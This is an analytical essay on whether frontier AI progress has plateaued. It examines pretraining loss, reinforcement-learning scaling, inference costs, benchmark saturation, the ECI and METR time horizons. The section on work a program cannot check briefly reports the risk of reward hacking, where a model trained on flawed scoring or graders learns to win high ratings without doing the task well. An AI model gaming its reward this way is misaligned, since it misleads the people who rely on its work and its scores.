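Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written about AI scaling, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph comes from how the company measured it. One of his concerns is that OpenAI tested its models on code and has trained recent ones with more emphasis on code. That emphasis would make a model better at predicting code but not at predicting anything else. The idea is plausible. Raschka cites deciding how much code to include in the training data as an example of the "boring" work that may still bring gains.

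Ivanov tested this on 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured their base models' losses on code, web text and a miscellaneous set, using only text from after the models' training cutoffs. Losses on the three sets were strongly correlated, and his main result was about the same whichever he used. This makes Ord's concern less likely to be right in general, but the sample didn't include OpenAI's models. Measuring losses on other kinds of text for the same 13 models would settle the question for OpenAI.

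The change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, is a more serious problem for the flat part of the curve. OpenAI switched from cl100k to o200k between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz relays a concern that the graph may not correct for this. If the old tokenizer splits a file into 250 tokens and the new one into 230, a model that predicts the whole file exactly as well as before has the same total error spread over fewer tokens, so its average loss rises by almost 9%. An uncorrected graph would then not show a real improvement of that size from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. Dividing the total error by the number of characters avoids the problem, and Ivanov made a correction of this kind.

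But that switch happened in 2024, so it can't have caused a break in February 2026.

OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small, which makes each loss less certain and means a few unusual files could affect it a lot. But every model was tested on the same files, so much of that error should cancel out in comparisons between two models. Only a large error could produce the fall of 0.143 between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra. Estimates of when the break came and how sharp it was are less certain, because they depend on small differences among a handful of models.

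Loss can also mislead because it depends on choices that have little to do with ability. Among Kaplan's examples, as reported by 机器之心, are changing how quickly the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) declines at the end of training and adding objectives besides predicting the next token. Either can raise the loss without making the finished model worse. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite if the test contained a single Z. Kaplan raised the problem because developers might exploit it if they agreed to limits based on loss. When loss is used to measure progress, the main risk is that these changes make models look worse than they are, so progress seems to level off when it hasn't.

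### Why test scores did not speed up as much

If better pretraining makes better models, a sharp fall in loss should show up in test scores. METR looked for a matching break in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and in its own composite, the METR Capability Index, and found none. This is probably the best reason to doubt that OpenAI's overall progress became several times faster in 2026.

Three METR researchers suggested an explanation on 5 December, in a note that was reviewed less than METR's full reports. Models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for instance to reason at length, and both indices allow many of them. OpenAI could therefore raise its scores in 2024 and 2025 with hardly any change in loss. If better base models then accounted for more of the gains in 2026, the scores could have kept rising at about the same rate while loss fell much faster.

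In a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores did the same in late 2025. Neither change coincides with the break in OpenAI's loss.

Losses on OpenAI's own code may exaggerate how much its base models improved. But Ivanov's results suggest that lower loss does go with higher ECI scores. In his sample, a base model's loss and release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in ECI. The best open-weight reasoning models gained 13.3 points a year. Among models with equal losses, scores still rose at about half that rate, so roughly 6.4 points a year of the gain was associated with better pretraining. Nobody has shown that a given drop in loss always corresponds to the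 same number of ECI points, so an exact match between the two was never likely.

### Compute, better methods or a backlog?

A graph by release date also mixes the effects of extra compute and better methods. Rahman, Guo and colleagues examined more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. The estimate is uncertain, with a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months.

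One can still compare OpenAI's loss with what the two formulas predict. Suppose a developer used five times as much compute each year, and better methods raised the combined effect to that of about 14 times the compute. By the 2020 formula, the loss should then fall by about 12% a year. Hoffmann's formula gives about 4%, starting from Chinchilla. OpenAI's loss fell by about 2.4% a year before the break and at a yearly rate of roughly 17% afterwards. The comparison is crude because nobody fitted either formula to OpenAI's code, but it suggests that the loss fell unusually slowly before 2026 and unusually fast afterwards.

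gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that covers both periods. The pseudonymous author thinks OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then fixed the problem with a model code-named Spud in about March 2026, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. After that, OpenAI could apply its accumulated improvements and use its spare compute for a few progressively larger runs. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, enough time for a large run of three to four months. gw does not claim that this is definitely true, but calls it the null hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out.

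It is a good explanation, and Anthropic's curve supports it. If pretraining had hit a general limit in 2023, Anthropic's loss should have stalled as well, but it fell from 0.313 to 0.279 over the next two years. Later Claude models had lower losses than the three Sonnet models whose equal losses, taken alone, look like a plateau. OpenAI also lowered its loss in the middle of its flat period with a larger model, GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not published how much compute GPT-4.5 took, so it is impossible to tell whether the improvement was as large as a scaling law would predict.

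The pretraining loss of most of the base models behind OpenAI's releases was flat from 2023 to 2025, then, and the new tokenizer may have made it look flatter than it was. In 2026 the company began releasing models with much better pretraining. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that pretraining had stopped producing gains, though it does not show that the gains came from sheer size. Kaplan says that improved algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability. 机器之心 reports his view that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single run, although it would still need a great deal of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

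If gw is right, OpenAI's recent pace should not last, because a company can only use up a backlog once. At that pace, 0.156 a year, its best model would go from 0.732 to 0.70, the top of Pachocki's next range, by about February 2027. At the average rate since GPT-4, about 0.04 a year, it would get there around September 2027.

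## How much do reinforcement learning and longer reasoning add, and can that continue?

Between GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI improved its models mostly through reinforcement learning (RL) and longer reasoning, and other developers soon did the same. At first this took little compute. Whether it can continue depends on how much compute each further gain takes.

### Learning from checkable tasks

RL needs a base model, a set of problems and a rule for scoring attempts, called a reward function (*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, 2026). The reward function can compare the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or run the model's code against a set of tests.

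Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe one such system in detail. The model receives 48 problems at a time and writes 16 answers to each, with up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning per answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The training program then compares each answer with the model's average on the same problem:

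advantage = reward − mean reward for that problem

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean score is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The program adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the right answers a little more likely and those in the wrong answers a little less likely. It repeats this thousands of times with new problems. Nobody shows the model how to solve the problems, so it can find methods that were not in its training text.

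When all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the base model solves a problem once in ten tries, 16 attempts will include at least one success 81% of the time. If it solves the problem once in a thousand tries, the chance falls to 1.6%, and most of the compute is wasted. Better pretraining therefore lets RL train on harder problems.

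### Turning extra computation into better answers

A model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token it writes, however hard the question is. Writing out its reasoning gives it more computation and lets it use each step as input to the next. It can try an approach, detect a mistake and start again. RL encourages this because it rewards any reasoning that ends in a right answer.

A developer can also run a model many times and keep the best result. If each independent attempt succeeds 20% of the time, ten attempts will include at least one right answer 89% of the time. But this only helps if a person or program can tell which answer is right.

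Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, says that some models benefit from extra computation only up to the most they used on a task in training, while others keep improving beyond that point. He thinks the ability to keep improving is fairly new, and that developers will extend it by managing long contexts better and having many copies of a model work together. If he is right, a developer can get results on very large tasks without training on tasks of that size.

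### Comparing models with equal pretraining

Kaplan's figures give a rough way to isolate what these methods add. When two models have nearly the same pretraining loss, better pretraining can't explain much of the difference between their scores. These pairs come from 机器之心's report of his charts, with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index:

| Earlier and later model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Gain |
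|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 0.904, 0.904 | 127, 142.5 | 15.5 |
| o1, o3 | 0.904, 0.902 | 142.5, 149 | 6.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279, 0.279 | 130, 132.9 | 2.9 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279, 0.279 | 132.9, 140.5 | 7.6 |
| Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1 | 0.250, 0.248 | 169.9, 174.6 | 4.7 |
| Internal Claude model (August 2026), Fable 5.2 | 0.238, 0.237 | 175.8, 179.4 | 3.6 |

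The largest gains came when each company introduced reasoning, OpenAI with o1 and Anthropic with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4.5, which had better pretraining, scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, less than half of o3's 22-point gain. Progress without reasoning had been slow. On the public version of the index, Epoch AI gives GPT-4 a score of 126.2 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130.0 in June 2024, a gain of under four points in 15 months, which is less than the uncertainty in GPT-4's score alone.

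RL is only one source of these gains, because developers also change the training data and the software around the model, and later models usually reason for longer. Toby Ord found that in the first move from base models to reasoning models, RL notably improved performance even at a fixed length of reasoning. But it also let models make good use of reasoning about 30 times longer, and that extra length improved performance much more than RL did at a fixed length. The comparison between companies is also rough, because Anthropic tested Claude at its best internal settings and OpenAI's models at their public ones.

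### How RL scales

Khatri and colleagues, a team from Meta and several universities, ran the first large public study of how results improve with RL compute. It took more than 400,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia's GB200 chips, mostly to train a small model of 8 billion parameters on mathematics. They held back 1,000 problems for testing and found that the share the model solved followed an S-shaped curve:

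R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the RL compute so far, R₀ is the share of problems solved at the start, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For the team's best recipe, ScaleRL, B was about 2 in one set of runs. With that value, a run has made 80% of its eventual gain at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid. After that, more compute on the same model and problems adds very little.

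The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of its longest run, and it closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. In a comparison with other published recipes, ScaleRL had the highest ceiling, which means that the small model would solve about 61% of the test problems with unlimited compute.

That ceiling applies only to a fixed model and fixed training data. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer reasoning and larger batches of problems also raised it. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and passed the small model's results with a sixth of the RL compute. So one RL run can flatten completely while the developer still has several ways to improve its next model. Many other recommended techniques made training faster but hardly changed the final level of performance.

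Later studies add detail, but at a smaller scale than the leading developers work at. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size and training settings follow power laws in compute, as in pretraining. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the flat top of the S-curve usually appears only late in training, after most researchers have run out of compute, so a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits about as well as the S-curve. Both gave reliable forecasts for mathematics at up to twice the compute, but were less accurate for coding and planning. OpenAI's RL compute rose more than tenfold from o1 to o3, a much bigger increase than the public forecasts cover.

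### Ord's case that RL is inefficient

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord used a chart from OpenAI's launch of o1 to compare the gains from scaling inference and RL. o1's score on the AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, rose from about 20% to 80% when it used 100 times as much inference compute. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL would take 10,000 times the compute. A later chart for o3 is consistent with this estimate, showing a rise from about 26% to 88% over a similar increase in RL compute.

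As a rule of thumb, multiplying RL compute by some factor helps as much as multiplying inference compute by the square root of that factor. OpenAI used about 100 times as much pretraining compute for GPT-4 as for GPT-3. Ord estimated that matching a jump of that size would take about 1,000 times the inference compute or a million times the RL compute.

Part of the reason is that RL learns so little from each attempt. In pretraining, every token corrects the model. In RL, a model may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. Ord estimated that RL gains less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining. Learning from longer tasks is harder still. *To Critic or Not to Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared two common RL methods in over 1,200 training runs. On longer and more complex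 tasks, the method that only compares attempts with one another needed larger batches to match the one that trains a second network to estimate how well an attempt is going.

Scaling up RL was cheap at first because developers started with so little of it. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL adds about 9% to total training compute. But once the two use equal amounts, as a chart from xAI suggested they did for Grok 4 in July 2025, the next tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord expected perhaps one more jump beyond GPT-5 before cheap scaling of RL ended. Developers would then have to rely on longer reasoning, which costs money every time someone uses the model.

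Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that a few points on a chart with no numbers on its horizontal axis are weak evidence for this conclusion. It adds that better methods can change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as an older method's, though at much smaller scales than o1 or o3. OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL in 2024, when RL was a small part of the budget.

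Ord's argument also depended on pretraining having stalled, but pretraining loss at OpenAI fell quickly in 2026, so longer reasoning was not the only way left to turn compute into capability. His arithmetic about growing from a small base, however, does not depend on the exact slope. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, compares the resources RL now needs to those of pretraining at the start of 2023, and says that frontier work of this kind is quickly getting out of reach for open research.

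### Are the gains too expensive to use?

If models improve mainly because their owners spend more on each task, the best results may cost more than people will pay. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord tested this with a METR chart showing how a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, grows with the budget. He divided the budget by the time horizon to get an hourly cost, then compared it with about $120 an hour for a human software engineer.

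At their cheapest points, the models cost between 40 cents an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (o3). They cost far more near the limits of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 an hour. Models with longer time horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord called this moderate evidence, because the chart had few models and METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from o1's price, which was probably too high.

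Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that the cost of running a model can rise for two reasons. The model may be doing larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them, or it may cost more relative to what a person would charge for the same task. Only the second threatens to make AI unaffordable. The post suggests that most of the progress in 2025 was of the first kind, though it illustrates this with invented data and allows that some results, such as gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, probably relied on much heavier spending.

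A follow-up on the Redwood Research blog used METR's data on individual tasks to compare what models and people cost. When a model succeeded at a task close in length to its time horizon, it typically cost about 3% of what a person would charge, with no upward trend from older models to newer ones. Even when the analysis counted an attempt as a success only if it cost less than 1/32 of the human price, time horizons since 2024 had doubled about every three months, almost the same rate as without the cost limit.

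The two sides get different answers largely because Ord measured the budget a model needs to reach a given time horizon, while the Redwood analysis measured the cost of individual tasks. The budget has to cover the longest and most expensive successful tasks, because they help raise the time horizon. Ord then divided that budget by the time horizon, which is shorter than those tasks. For GPT-5, the median successful task of one to two hours cost $1.29, but Ord's method requires a budget of more than $10 to reach a time horizon in that range.

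The Redwood figure is more useful for deciding whether to use a model, but it needs some adjustment because it covers only successes, and models may succeed mostly on cheap tasks. If half of all attempts fail and failures cost as much as successes, each finished task costs about 6% of the human price instead of 3%, plus the cost of checking which attempts worked. Including failures raised the costs of some reasoning models, such as o1 and o3, but did not produce an upward trend. Ord's figures are better evidence that the last improvements in a model's record score can be very expensive.

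The price of a capability also falls after it first appears. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath. That December, GPT-5.2 reached about the same score with 5 million tokens, at about a third of the cost. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given benchmark score fell quickly, though much of the progress on benchmarks had required more expensive models. These figures may overstate the fall, because small models trained to imitate large ones tend to do better on benchmarks than on other tasks.

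### Was it a one-off?

When RL used 1% as much compute as pretraining, a developer could increase it a hundredfold while only doubling the cost of training. After that one-time increase, RL can grow no faster than the whole training budget unless the developer takes compute away from pretraining. The gains from RL would then be smaller but would continue. If training compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI reports, and Ord's square-root rule holds, each year's increase in RL would help about as much as multiplying inference compute by 2.2.

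nostalgebraist offers some support for a one-time effect. OpenAI and Anthropic have each doubled their pace only once, and nostalgebraist suggests that both changes came from large-scale RL, which Anthropic adopted later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leads to another explanation. As Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises it, METR thinks that most of Anthropic's speed-up is probably due to AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

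But if the gains came only from RL catching up with pretraining, progress should have slowed once RL had caught up. nostalgebraist finds that each company has roughly kept its faster pace. For OpenAI, better pretraining may have taken over from RL as the source of the gains in 2026. The Claude models in the table are a better test because their losses are so close. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet, the AECI rose by 10.5 points in eight months, or 1.3 a month. It rose by 2.4 points a month from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, and Fable 5.2 scored 3.6 points above the August model. These figures are uncertain because there are so few models and the August model may have been unfinished, but they show no sign that the gains had run out by Fable 5.2.

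A better base model also makes RL more productive. Khatri and colleagues' larger model improved faster during RL and had a higher ceiling, so each improvement in pretraining allows further gains from RL.

### Work that a program cannot check

A program can check a sum or a piece of code thousands of times a second, but it can't easily judge whether a business plan is wise, and the plan's real results may take years. For tasks like this, developers can train on people's preferences or have another model grade the answers, but the model may then learn to get better ratings without doing better work. Kaplan warned that even a small flaw in how a task is scored can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of doing the task well, and Anthropic has thousands of RL environments where such flaws could occur.

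So the gains may stay close to the tasks that developers train on. Khatri and colleagues found that training on one set of mathematics problems also improved results on the AIME, but the AIME is also a mathematics test. A model they trained on mathematics and code together improved at both, which shows that RL can handle a mixture but doesn't show that skill at one carries over to the other. They left open whether the gains extend more widely. We can't tell from the AECI either, because it combines benchmarks, and a benchmark needs a scoring rule.

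Researchers also disagree about what RL changes inside a model. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that the changes were small and mostly affected formatting features in the model's later layers. Adjusting those features directly, without RL, recovered about 80% of the gain. On this evidence, RL mostly brings out abilities that the base model already had. If so, RL might still help with tasks the model wasn't trained on by teaching general habits such as checking an answer, but it could not supply missing knowledge or judgement. Other researchers, however, have found that long RL training lets a small model find solutions that its base model could not. Frontier developers use far more RL than any of these experiments, so their models may have learned more from it.

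If developers can make more kinds of work checkable, they can train models on that work directly instead of waiting for skills to transfer. Epoch AI says much of the effort since o1 and o3 has gone into applying RL to areas other than mathematics and code. This can spread the gains widely, but someone has to build tasks and a reliable way to score them for each new kind of work.

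## What do benchmarks and task-length measures show about the pace?

Researchers measure progress mostly on tasks that a program can score, the same kind that developers use for reinforcement learning. Because every such test has a maximum score, its results must eventually flatten even if the models keep improving steadily.

### How saturation imitates a plateau

Most benchmarks mix easier and harder questions. As models improve, the share they answer correctly tends to follow an S-shaped logistic curve:

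σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here x is the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty, in arbitrary units. When the two are equal, x is zero and the model scores 50%. A two-unit gain in capability then raises the score to 88%. The same gain from x = 3 to x = 5 raises it from 95% to 99%. On a chart of scores, progress would seem to have slowed from 38 points to 4, although the model improved by the same amount each time.

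FrontierMath has passed through most of this curve in two years. The last column converts the best scores into units of x:

| Date | Best score | x |
|---|---|---|
| Before o3 | 2% | −3.9 |
| December 2024 | 24% | −1.2 |
| End of 2025 | 40.7% | −0.4 |
| September 2026 | 94% | +2.8 |

These units are rough, because the scores come from different sources and the curve is only an approximation. Still, the best score rose by 0.8 units in all of 2025 and by 3.1 in the first nine months of 2026. These gains show no slowdown, but the test can no longer detect one, because another gain of 3.1 units would add less than six points to the best score.

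Scores have more room to rise on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many disciplines. The best model scored 8% when the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced the test in January 2025. Anthropic reports 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. That model used tools, which may account for part of the rise. A gain of two log-odds units would raise its score to about 96%, and another two would add only about four points.

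Real tests often flatten sooner because some of their questions contain errors. METR researcher David Rein calls the resulting limit a "noise ceiling" in the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a model that gets everything right will score about 95%. Researchers usually respond by writing a harder test, but this produces a series of short score curves, which don't show how fast models are improving unless someone can join them.

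### Joining many tests into one scale

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) does this. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives the formula behind it:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. The slope α_b measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise as capability increases, and σ is the logistic curve. If the slope is 1, a model that scores 88% has a capability two units above the benchmark's difficulty. One that scores 27% is one unit below it, so the two models are three units apart in capability.

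Epoch AI uses only the scores to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope, choosing the values that reproduce the scores most closely. The data cover about 200 models and 50 benchmarks, and most models have been tested on only a minority of the benchmarks. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have none in common. Suppose an old model was tested on an easy benchmark, a new model on a hard one, and a third model on both. The third model's two scores indicate how much harder the hard benchmark is, so the old and new models can go on the same scale.

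The numbers on this scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI originally gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and later rescaled the index so that it scored 150. A model at 150 is therefore not 20% more capable than one at 125, and only the differences between scores could mean anything. According to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the top two models in November 2026 were Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

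Epoch AI still needs new, harder tests to place the best models accurately. The index in principle solves the problem of saturation, because it counts a rise from 95% to 99% as much as one from 50% to 88%. But on a test of 100 questions, a rise from 95% to 99% is only four more correct answers, which a little luck can produce.

### Measuring progress in hours of human work

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. Its easiest tasks, such as picking out which of several files probably contains a password, take seconds. Writing a short script to process a table of data takes minutes. In one of the hardest tasks Rein describes, an engineer needs about eight hours to repair a neural network's scrambled embeddings (the numbers it uses to represent tokens).

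To get these times, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so that one very slow person doesn't dominate the result. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length. Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the chance is 50%. The horizon for 80% success is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β is 1 and about a tenth when β is 0.6.

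A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times are for newcomers, such as a freelancer who has never seen the project.

The seven-month doubling time in METR's original March 2025 paper means that horizons grow about 3.3-fold a year. On the same tasks, the horizons of models released since 2024 doubled about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year. Starting from one hour, horizons would reach about 11 hours after two years at the slower rate and about 100 hours at the faster one.

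METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the estimates in January with more tasks, 228 instead of 170. The brackets give 95% intervals where METR published them:

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
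| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The pace since 2023 looks faster on the new tasks mainly because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The models themselves hadn't changed, and METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The choice of tasks alone can therefore shorten the measured doubling time by a fifth, so a modest reported speed-up or slowdown may not reflect a real change in pace.

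The length of the horizon also varies greatly with the kind of work. METR (2026) reported that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. The trends over time were similarly exponential.

### Did progress speed up?

The table suggests an acceleration, but people who search a noisy series for a break will often find one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) used a stricter test, fitting curves to the earlier data and checking how well they predicted later models.

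The study used four measures of capability. Two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The researchers built the third from several mathematics tests, including FrontierMath, and the fourth from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. They tried eight curves on each, where y is capability and t is time:

| Curve | Formula or method | Implied pace |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | Constant |
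| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump, then a new constant pace |
| Broken line | One line, or two with a break that the data choose | At most one change |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises steadily |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises at a rate set by p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Rises by a fixed percentage |
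| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

The researchers first fitted each curve to the early models only, using at least four or five data points, and measured its errors on later models. They then added one more observation and repeated the process. They had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their predictions up to six months ahead. They also prepared the data in four ways, partly because a company that releases models more often can seem to be making faster progress. They checked whether dropping a single model, or a block containing a tenth of the data, would change which curve predicted best.

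Progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index had clearly sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023. Separate trends for reasoning models and other models predicted best overall. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the study could not establish an exact rate, or whether the pace had risen once or was still rising. "Reasoning" is also a loose label, because developers began using more reinforcement learning and more inference compute within the same few months, and the data can't separate the effects.

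WeirdML V2 was the exception, with a single straight line predicting its results best. Models on this benchmark get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. But the record includes only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change in pace.

Epoch AI cautions that the three measures on which progress sped up cover mostly programming and mathematics, where developers have worked hardest and a program can check the answer. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

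The data in that study end in April 2026. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's later estimate that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to Mowshowitz, METR's broader estimate is that capabilities are advancing about 1.3 to 3 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Reasoning models had already arrived by then, so this would be a further acceleration, though METR measured it at only one company. Even the low end of the range would mean that progress has sped up, which is hard to reconcile with a plateau.

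### METR's November update

By the spring of 2026, METR's tasks were barely hard enough to measure the best models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. People had completed only five of its 31 longest tasks under timed conditions.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, extended METR's measurements to tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, although models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. So the time-horizon trend did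 not level off on the expanded set of tasks.

The lengths of longer tasks are uncertain because METR can rarely have several people spend weeks on each one. In a March analysis of the previous set of tasks, METR (2026) found that about 80% of researchers' estimates of a task's length were within a factor of four of the true figure. Such errors tend to lengthen the best models' horizons, since the tasks with the longest estimates are likely to include many overestimates. One rough correction cut the top horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

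METR tested other analytical choices on Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut this to just over seven hours. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR suspects the drop only shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%. Even changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes lowered its horizon, to nine hours. The model had failed a few very easy tasks, which made the fitted curve slope more gently and reach 50% success at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper.

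The doubling time is much more reliable than any one horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) adjusted the human task times to allow for failed attempts, small samples and guesses. Counting the failures lengthened horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This makes sense because if every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same.

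An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and true growth would be faster than measured. METR's January note raises a similar concern about the long tasks that nobody has timed. If METR has consistently overestimated or underestimated their length, it may also have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025.

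### Do equal steps on the scale mean equal progress?

To tell whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, one needs a scale on which each step stands for the same amount of improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer. In an essay published on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2026, Gregory Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has such a scale, a problem that more tasks and better timing would not solve. The measures can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. Similarly, a pupil who gets six questions right out of ten is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but the scores don't show that the first is 50% better.

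The ECI has this problem too, even though it converts scores into units, because the size of those units comes from a logistic curve that Epoch AI assumes has the same basic shape for every benchmark. If the shape can differ between benchmarks, the data determine only the order of the models, not the distances between them. Lewis accepts, however, that using another standard curve would leave the broad picture much the same.

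He is more worried about how people choose the tests. Researchers design benchmarks to separate the models that exist at the time. Many new ones appeared from 2024 onward, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strong. Their slopes are also about 1.5 times steeper on average, so they separate similar models more sharply than the older tests did. Adding them may have tilted the index towards what the new models do well, in the same months that it began to rise faster.

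A similar change in tests may affect the time horizon. METR combined a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones. Long tasks separate models more sharply, because small improvements at each step compound. Lewis found that scores begin to rise faster at about the point where models have mastered the short tasks and further gains come from the longer ones. If he is right, the accelerations in the ECI and the time horizon don't corroborate each other, because a change in tests could have produced both. WeirdML V2, a single benchmark with no such change, showed no acceleration. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive.

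He also questions what the exponential growth means. On METR's tasks, each extra six percentage points in a model's raw score corresponds to roughly one doubling of its horizon, so results that form a straight line when plotted as scores form an exponential curve when plotted as horizons. Lewis suggests that the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty, in which case steady improvement by AI would produce exponential growth in hours. Treating hours as capability would also have the odd result that the upgrade from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which raised the horizon from 293 minutes to 719, was a bigger advance than everything before it in the history of AI.

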